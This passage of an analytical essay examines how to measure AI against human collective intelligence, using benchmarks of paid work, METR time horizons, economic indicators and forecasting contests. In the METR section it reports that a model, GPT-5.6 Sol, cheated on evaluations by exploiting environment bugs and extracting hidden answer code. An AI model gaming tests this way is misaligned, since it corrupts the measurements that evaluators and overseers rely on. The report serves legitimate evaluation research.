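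effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent advisers, a hundred are worth about nine, and a million are worth about ten. The equivalent number of independent advisers can't exceed 1/r, however many copies you add. The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler described this limit for human advisers in 1985.

People share errors too. When Dražen Prelec and colleagues (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. Asking another million people would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. If the errors of all eight billion people had a correlation of 0.1, humanity would also count as ten independent advisers, and a data centre with a million copies would equal it by this measure. Humanity has the advantage only if its errors are less correlated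 than the machines' errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The 60% is a rate of agreement, so it can't go into the formula as r, and a fair comparison with people would need the same measurement for them. Copies of a single model probably have even more in common than these different models did.

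The discount applies when many minds judge the same question and nobody can check the answer, as when a committee decides which line of research to fund. It doesn't apply when the work divides into separate pieces. A million copies of an AI can translate a million documents, even if they all mistranslate the same idiom. Genewein and colleagues mention a case in which AI ported a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks. This kind of job is easy to divide, and programmers can test the results.

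The discount also matters less when one success is enough and can be checked automatically. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Once a flaw is confirmed, the number of failed attempts doesn't matter. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Shared blind spots still set a limit, because if every copy lacks the necessary idea, every attempt will fail.

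A forecaster could easily turn any of these totals into a question with a clear answer. For computation, the question might be whether Epoch's estimate of the world's AI chips will exceed four billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, which is humanity's total at 10^15 operations a second per brain. Epoch's published estimate would settle the question, but the answer would be the same whether the chips were used to design vaccines or generate spam, so such totals have weak construct validity. Their link to intelligence depends entirely on the conversion rate, whether operations per brain or tokens per day's work, and counting chips or tokens cannot show whether that rate is right.

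## Tests on paid work and economy-wide statistics

Researchers can give an AI a job that a professional has already done for pay and compare the results, which is a more direct approach than counting chips or tokens. Three tests of this kind produce regular scores. In all of them, the AI competes against one professional at a time, who is much easier to beat than the best person in the world, let alone a research field.

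### GDPval

In the OpenAI paper *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe a test built from work that people do at a computer. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each sector. The 44 chosen occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

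For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation compare the AI's product with the professional's without knowing which is which. The AI's score is

score = (wins + ties) / comparisons

A score of 50% is therefore slightly below parity. Suppose two equally good accountants competed and the graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties. Each would win 40% but score 60%, because ties count toward both scores. The public leaderboard also reports wins alone, as Epoch AI notes, so a forecaster has to specify which figure the forecast uses.

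When OpenAI launched GDPval in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, leave GDPval out.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, runs its own version of GDPval with chess-style ratings. GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it scored higher on the firm's overall index. By the usual chess formula, a 45-point deficit means Astra would win about 44% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have put less work into each product. A forecast that depends on a GDPval score could fail because a developer made its new model do less work per task.

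Graders often disagree, so an AI whose work was slightly better than the professional's would still lose many comparisons. In the original study, two human experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

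GDPval scores are already around 85%, which leaves little room to distinguish better models. Patwardhan and colleagues say the method has no upper limit, because testers can replace the professional's product with one from a stronger model. The scores would then stay informative, but they would compare AI with AI. To compare AI with humanity, testers would instead need to replace the lone professional with a large team and allow much more time.

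### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval tests single pieces of work, while *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whole freelance projects. It includes 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. In another, a tree-care company wants a one-minute animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover.

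Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At launch in October 2025, the best system passed on six projects, a rate of 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These results predate GPT-6 Astra.

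The Decoder reported Fable 5's score as 16.1% rather than 15.8%, probably because testing was unfinished. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Passing 35 of 218 gives 16.1%, and passing 38 of 240 gives 15.8%, so the evaluators seem to have completed the remaining 22 later. A question with a threshold of 16% could therefore have resolved differently depending on when someone checked the score. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have fallen to 14.6%, and a question with a threshold of 15% could have had the same problem.

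The score rose partly because the models improved and partly because the Center for AI Safety gave the AI systems better tools, including more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Each project had a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Since the score depends on more than the model, a forecast's resolution criteria would have to specify the tools and the budget as well as the test.

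GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so the choice of test would determine whether a forecast that AI will match professionals at digital work was correct. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index include far more 3D modelling, animation and audio, and one bad component can make an otherwise good project fail. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed.

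The fake picture also shows why automated grading is hard. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it passed about the same share of older models' projects as human evaluators did. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. According to the Center, a judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, which is what current AI systems do worst. Human graders will also struggle if AI overtakes them. An architect can tell whether a floor plan is acceptable, but may not be able to tell whether it is better than anything a human architect could draw.

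### METR's time horizon

Pass rates are hard to extrapolate because they stop at 100%. METR's time horizon instead measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate.

The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve,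 which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human working time, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives ½. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the AI has an 80% chance of completing a ten-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes, which would matter more to an employer who needs near-certainty.

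A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. METR points out that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, so it isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

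Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. A month of work is two doublings from a 40-hour week, so if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027.

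This extrapolation can't continue for long, because nobody can be timed on a task that takes longer than a career. A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, or 2,000 work weeks, and eleven more doublings would take the horizon past that by early 2030. METR also excludes work that splits easily into separate parts, so a thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. The scale therefore can't be extended by adding up the hours of everybody in a large organisation, as one might want to do for DeepMind's 300,000 person-years.

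### How reliable the horizons are

The choice of tasks already limits what METR can measure. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours, but acknowledged that the newest models failed at relatively few of them. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model solves nearly everything, METR can't determine the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. Understanding AI reports that the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

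Cheating can change the result even more. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR obtained three very different horizons from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
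|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a question named only "METR's estimate", its outcome would depend on a scoring decision made after the test.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks nobody finished. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors that affect every task equally don't change the growth rate, so it is safer to use than any single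 horizon. However, the growth rate could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the analysis couldn't check.

Growth in the horizon may not reflect steady growth in ability either, because a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

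Outside software, human working time may not predict how hard a task is for AI at all. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. AI could finish some digital art that takes a person hours, but couldn't transcribe a short piece of music. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

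In the November update, METR tried to cover more of this range with tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models extensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but such training is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as when a scientist chooses what to study.

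### The missing work of coordination

| Test | Who the human is | Best score when introduced | Latest leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | one experienced professional | 47.6% wins or ties | 84.9% (April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | a paid freelance professional | 2.5% of projects | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Time horizon | a contractor new to the project | about 110 minutes | about a work week (November 2026) |

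None of these scores compares AI with a firm or a government. To open a new ward, a hospital needs people to write the staff rota and draw the floor plan, but also to find out what the nurses want, settle an argument with the surgeons and notice that the plan breaks the fire code. GDPval's tasks leave out communication between people, as well as work that needs proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge.

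Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this and plan more interactive versions. They note that real workers often have to work out what the task is, and that the models they tested did worse when the request gave less context. METR advises readers to think of the human in its measurements as a new hire or freelancer, who would take longer than an employee familiar with the project. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, review GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on these tests rise, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job.

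AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis, gives models multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of files. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 rating points higher than its predecessor on this test, but 45 points lower on the firm's version of GDPval. These results suggest that longer projects measure something that short tasks miss.

Broader evidence also suggests that no single date will mark AI's arrival at professional level. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's results on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI mostly improves gradually at many kinds of task at once (a rising tide), rather than suddenly mastering a few kinds at a time (a crashing wave). If ability rises gradually, moving a threshold from 80% to 90% can change the date AI reaches it by months or years.

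### From tasks to output

Even a machine that does its tasks perfectly may add little to what an organisation produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose results MIT Sloan described in September in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Measuring output by lines of code would therefore greatly overstate the change that users saw.

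A simple formula explains how this can happen. Suppose a product takes one unit of human work, and AI makes a share s of that work instant. Each product then needs only 1 − s units, so the same people can make

speedup = 1 / (1 − s)

times as many. If AI makes half the work instant, output doubles. At 90% it rises tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. Computer scientists know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used it in 1967 to show the limits of running a program on many processors.

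If AI only makes the share s faster, by a factor of k, the formula becomes

speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Coding output rose by 180%, which means coding went 2.8 times as fast, while releases rose by 30%. This would happen if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Making coding instant would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it, and get it approved. This illustration is rough because the 180% is the largest effect in the study, and some of the extra code may have gone into projects that nobody intended to release.

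The formula assumes that people can move to the work that remains. If the programmers can't help with testing, output may not rise at all. The formula also assumes that the work stays the same. But a company with instant coding might reorganise, for example by building ten prototypes and letting customers choose.

Waiting time creates a similar limit. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of which go to clinical trials, then AI that did everything else instantly would make the process only 1.7 times as fast. DeepMind's definition of ASI would require finishing the drug ten times sooner, which no machine could do without shortening the trials. Estimates of AI's share of laboratory research, which a later section examines, have the same weakness.

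### Economic growth

A forecaster could wait for AI's effects to appear in economic statistics instead of testing AI on tasks. Official statistics cover everyone's work, including coordination, and statistical agencies have no reason to favour an AI company. Patwardhan and colleagues tested models directly because these statistics would show AI's effects late. Electricity, aircraft and computers each took years or decades to spread through the economy.

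World output, adjusted for inflation, grows by about 3% a year and doubles in roughly 23 years. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. At 30%, output would double about every 2.6 years. No past technology has brought world growth close to that rate.

One question that would be easy to resolve is whether the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2032 will report real growth in world output above 30% for 2031. Naming the edition matters because statisticians revise their figures. For example, the US government first reported that the economy shrank at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, but later revised the fall to more than 8%.

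Measuring growth for the whole world also prevents some false alarms, because a single country's economy can grow quickly for reasons other than a rise in intelligence. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because of offshore oil. Ireland reported growth of 26% for 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved assets there on paper.

A false negative is more likely. The bottleneck formula implies that making 90% of all work instant would multiply output tenfold. If that took ten years, output would grow about 26% a year, so even a change that large could miss the threshold. Regulation could slow growth further. An AI might diagnose illness better than every doctor, but it would add little to output if the law still required a doctor to examine each patient. Surveys that ask experts when full automation will be feasible, covered in a later section, avoid the problem of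 adoption but replace statistics with opinions.

GDP also gives less weight to things as they become cheap. For example, American farms produce far more food than they did in 1900 with a small fraction of the workers, yet farming accounts for only about 1% of US GDP. If AI made legal advice almost free, the advice might improve greatly while the legal industry's share of the economy shrank.

### Labour's share and Nordhaus's tests

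Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital. If machines could do every job more cheaply than people, we would expect labour's share to fall a long way. The International Labour Organization estimates that it is slightly over half worldwide. One possible question is whether the organization's estimate for 2031 will be below 40%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a quarterly figure for American businesses, which would give an earlier signal, though only for the United States.

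Labour's share can also rise as AI does more of the work. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in an industry for almost nothing, but the product still needs people for the other 10%. Customers then pay mainly for those people, and labour's share rises. It falls only when machines can replace people in the remaining work too, or when the AI's owners can charge high prices for its use. A low share wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, since landlords and monopolies also take income that might have gone to workers. The share also depends on how statisticians define pay. They count much of an AI engineer's stock compensation as income from work, and they have to estimate how much of self-employed people's income is pay for their work.

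The economist William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) combines several indicators to test whether the economy is nearing a point after which growth keeps accelerating as computing and AI improve. Whether this can happen depends on how easily information technology can substitute for everything else in the economy. If substitution is easy, cheap computing replaces scarce labour, and growth can accelerate without limit. If it is hard, the scarce inputs hold growth back, as in the bottleneck formula.

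Nordhaus looked for several signs in economic data:

- Productivity growth is accelerating.
- Capital's share of income is rising.
- The stock of capital is growing faster than output.
- Information technology makes up a growing part of the capital stock.

Nordhaus concluded from the evidence at the time that the singularity was not near. Anyone could repeat the exercise each year with national accounts, and requiring several signs at once guards against coincidence better than relying on labour's share alone. The last sign is now particularly easy to trigger. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), corporate investment in AI more than doubled worldwide in 2025. New data centres add to the stock of information technology as soon as companies build them, even if they later stand idle. It is much harder to accelerate productivity by spending money, so a question should probably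 require accelerating productivity.

### AI revenue against world wages

Revenue offers a way to weight AI's output by what customers will pay for it. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported from the company's filing in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is $68 billion a year. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and if about half goes to labour, people earn around $60 trillion:

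$68 billion / $60 trillion ≈ 0.11%

Anthropic's revenue was therefore about 0.11% of the world's pay for work. Including other AI companies would raise this share, but even five times Anthropic's revenue would be less than 0.6%.

Such a gap would close quickly if recent growth continued. Revenue was $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, so it had grown twelvefold. At that rate, Anthropic alone would earn as much as all the world's workers by the spring of 2029. Growth slowed to 47% in the latest quarter, but that would still multiply revenue by 4.7 each year and match workers' earnings by early 2031. Neither rate can last that long, because customers would have to pay an AI company more than half of today's world output. Dates extrapolated from such a small starting point are therefore unreliable.

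A question could set a lower threshold, such as whether the combined revenue of named AI companies will exceed 5% of world labour income. The revenue figures would come from company filings, and world labour income would be calculated from International Monetary Fund and International Labour Organization figures. The rules would have to prevent double counting, because a software firm that pays Anthropic for Claude and resells it to a bank would report some of the same money again. The revenue data would have gaps, because some companies don't publish accounts and some large ones don't report AI revenue separately.

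Falling prices are a deeper problem. Revenue is price times quantity, and how quantity responds to price depends on what economists call the elasticity of demand, ε. If ε stays constant, then

revenue ∝ price^(1 − ε)

A thousandfold fall in prices, like the fall in cost per answer that Altman described, would make revenue about 32 times as large if the elasticity of demand were 1.5, because customers would buy so much more. If the elasticity were 0.5, revenue would fall to about 1/32 of its former level. The AI would be equally capable in both cases. Strong competition among developers would push prices down faster, so AI could look less important because several companies were able to make it.

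Some of AI's value never becomes revenue. This includes consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have paid for something and what they did pay. Stanford HAI estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026. GDP leaves this out, along with most of the benefit of free search engines. Estimates of consumer surplus often rely on asking people how much money they would accept to give something up, so they are less reliable than a company's accounts.

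Revenue and worker-equivalents also give very different estimates of how much work AI does. At the world's average pay, Anthropic's revenue would be enough to employ about four million people. In the earlier calculation, the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could do the work of at least 60 million people. Even if all AI companies together earned five times as much as Anthropic, their revenue would cover only a third of that number. Either the chips do much less useful work than the calculation assumes, or customers pay far less for a machine's work than for a person's, and we can't determine which from revenue alone.

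## Contests between AI and organised groups of people

All the tests on paid work compare AI with one professional at a time. In a few activities, though, many people have combined their thinking into a single answer, and an AI can compete with that answer directly. The early examples were in games, but the best ones are now in forecasting.

### Chess and Go

On 21 June 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the leading chess player, began an online game against the public, who chose each move by vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

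The crowd's size doesn't explain why the game was close, since Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten another crowd of internet voters three years earlier. In 1999 the host, Microsoft, recruited four young players to recommend moves and gave the voters a message board and 18 hours to argue. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a tree of analysis that recorded every suggestion on the board and every refutation, and much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. At move 18 the other three advisers all preferred a different move, but hers still won the vote by 43% to 35%.

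Choosing a chess move is a disjunctive task, so the crowd had to recognise the best idea anyone had found, and Krush's tree helped thousands of amateurs do that. Kasparov consulted two other grandmasters and some of the voters ran chess programs, so the two sides were less distinct than "one man against the world" suggests.

In May 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat a team of five leading Chinese professionals, who could discuss every move. In the same week it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to none. One game is not enough to tell how much stronger the five were together than any of them alone, but whatever they gained by conferring was too little to win. They had all studied much the same games, so they probably shared many misjudgements that agreement between them would not have corrected.

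Both games show that a group's strength depends on how it is organised, so a machine's victory over one group is only weak evidence that it would beat a better organised one. This limitation still matters in forecasting, but it hardly matters in chess and Go because the machines' lead has since grown so large.

### How forecasts are scored and pooled

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then take

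Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

and average over all the questions. Lower is better. If you give an election result an 80% chance and it happens, you score 0.04. If it doesn't, you score 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A forecasting score of 0.05, where lower is better, would be very poor for predicting whether the sun will rise but extraordinarily good for predicting close elections, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing the questions. A person who answers a week later also has another week's news to draw on. A comparison is therefore meaningful only if both sides answer the same questions at about the same time, or if the analysis adjusts convincingly for the differences.

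Forecasters pool their judgement in two main ways. The website Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Prediction markets sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, for example $1, if an event happens. Anyone who thinks the chance is 50% has a reason to buy at 36 cents, and buying pushes the price up. The price therefore comes to reflect what all the traders know, weighted by how much money they will risk.

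Pooling works because individual errors partly cancel. For a simple average, the gain has an exact size:

Brier score of the average = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people give probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. For a given level of individual accuracy, averaging improves the score more when the forecasters disagree more. A crowd has this advantage over a single AI forecast, so most of the serious AI entrants also combine several forecasts.

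Pooled forecasts have a good record. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts were generally well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Good calibration does not by itself show skill. A third of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament resolved Yes, so anyone who answered 33% every time would have been well calibrated without knowing anything about the questions.

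### Metaculus: bots against professionals

Metaculus runs the cleanest contest between AI and an organised group. It chooses ten "Pro Forecasters" with excellent records on the site and gives them a sample of the questions it gives to AI bots. Typical questions are how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. The Pros have three days to forecast, and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and can't see what the Pros have said.

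Many bots enter (173 in spring 2026 and 274 in summer), so Metaculus needs a fair way to pick a team. It ranks them on the questions that the Pros don't receive, which works as a qualifying round, and combines the forecasts of the top ten. The bot team's score on each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 66%, the bots score −9.5. Zero means equal, and a positive score means the bots did better.

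| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the spring result comes from 99 shared questions. Wilson (2026) published the summer figure on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, with a p-value of 0.935. The last interval in the table is an approximation derived from that p-value. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, and by summer 2026 the difference was 0.3%.

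That is a statistical tie, but the interval is so wide that either side could be several points better. Individual rankings still favour people slightly. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. The Pros also did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

Adding more bots did not help. In summer, a team of all 274 scored −12.08, because most of the bots were weak and lowered the result. The ten best bots were hardly organised, since Metaculus only combined their answers. The Pros could argue with one another but only tied.

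Metaculus also ranks ordinary AI models, without special forecasting software, on most of its open questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 0 on this scale, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, which also reports that bots were nearing the accuracy of the community prediction. In July, the blogger Scott Alexander added an allowance for good forecasting software in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which put the best AI at about 31, against 36 for the Pros.

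Alexander concluded that the best bots and the best people were too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps very slightly ahead in finance and people very slightly ahead elsewhere. The evidence included the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions in which people and bots compete individually. In the spring 2026 Cup, people came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. But on 20 August, with the tournament still under way, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points to Ben Shindel's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

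De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cups to exhibition matches. This caution is justified because luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and Preseen's bot Chestnut had fallen to 40th. By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top people on traditional questions. The December result from Metaculus supports the claim that they equal top people, but not yet that they beat them.

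### ForecastBench and the price everybody saw

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with "superforecasters", people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which keeps adding new questions. All its questions are about the future, so models can't have seen the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as share prices, where a computer has obvious advantages.

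In October 2025, superforecasters still led by a gap that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called modest in *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A test of whether its accuracy differed from the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side.

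This is weaker evidence than Metaculus's, because the two sides answered different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that 39 superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have since resolved. A system that entered in 2026 answered none of those. ForecastBench bridges the gap on market questions by subtracting the market's own Brier score:

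adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market price's Brier score

The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003 on the same questions, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. Each beat the market by a similar margin on its own set of questions. The comparison assumes the market was equally hard to beat in both periods. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, the comparison understates Cassi's performance.

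Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and it means ForecastBench measured the superforecasters below their best. The institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

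The more interesting objection is about copying. ForecastBench shows its entrants a recent market price for each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus worked out what an entrant would score by repeating the price and adding nothing, using ForecastBench's published index, which is

100 × (1 − √Brier score)

after adjustment for difficulty. Guessing 50% every time gives 50 on this index, and perfect foresight gives 100.

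| Entrant, market questions | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, so most of the systems would have done better by copying the market forecast they were given. No entry did significantly better than the market after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters both did before the correction.

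The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right". So everybody on this leaderboard started from a crowd's judgement, and the contest measured how much each could add to it. The baseline models' score of 51.5 suggests that they had very little forecasting skill without the crowd, though many of those runs used models that are now old.

The index's changing scale also causes a problem for forecasting questions that use a fixed score. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed, because newer market questions were harder and the index rescales everyone's score to match. In a question about whether AI would pass 80, the threshold could have become harder to reach every month. Asking whether AI would rank above the superforecasters would have avoided this problem.

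### Whether there is room above the best people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that forecasting bots will stay at roughly their current level. AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, they write in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, such as chess. They argue that much of the error in geopolitical forecasts comes from chance, and that trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

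The argument has a precise form. If an event's true chance is q and you forecast p, the Brier score you should expect is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. If a candidate's true chance of winning an election is 60%, the first part is 0.24. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.25 on average, so perfect judgement would improve the score by only 0.01.

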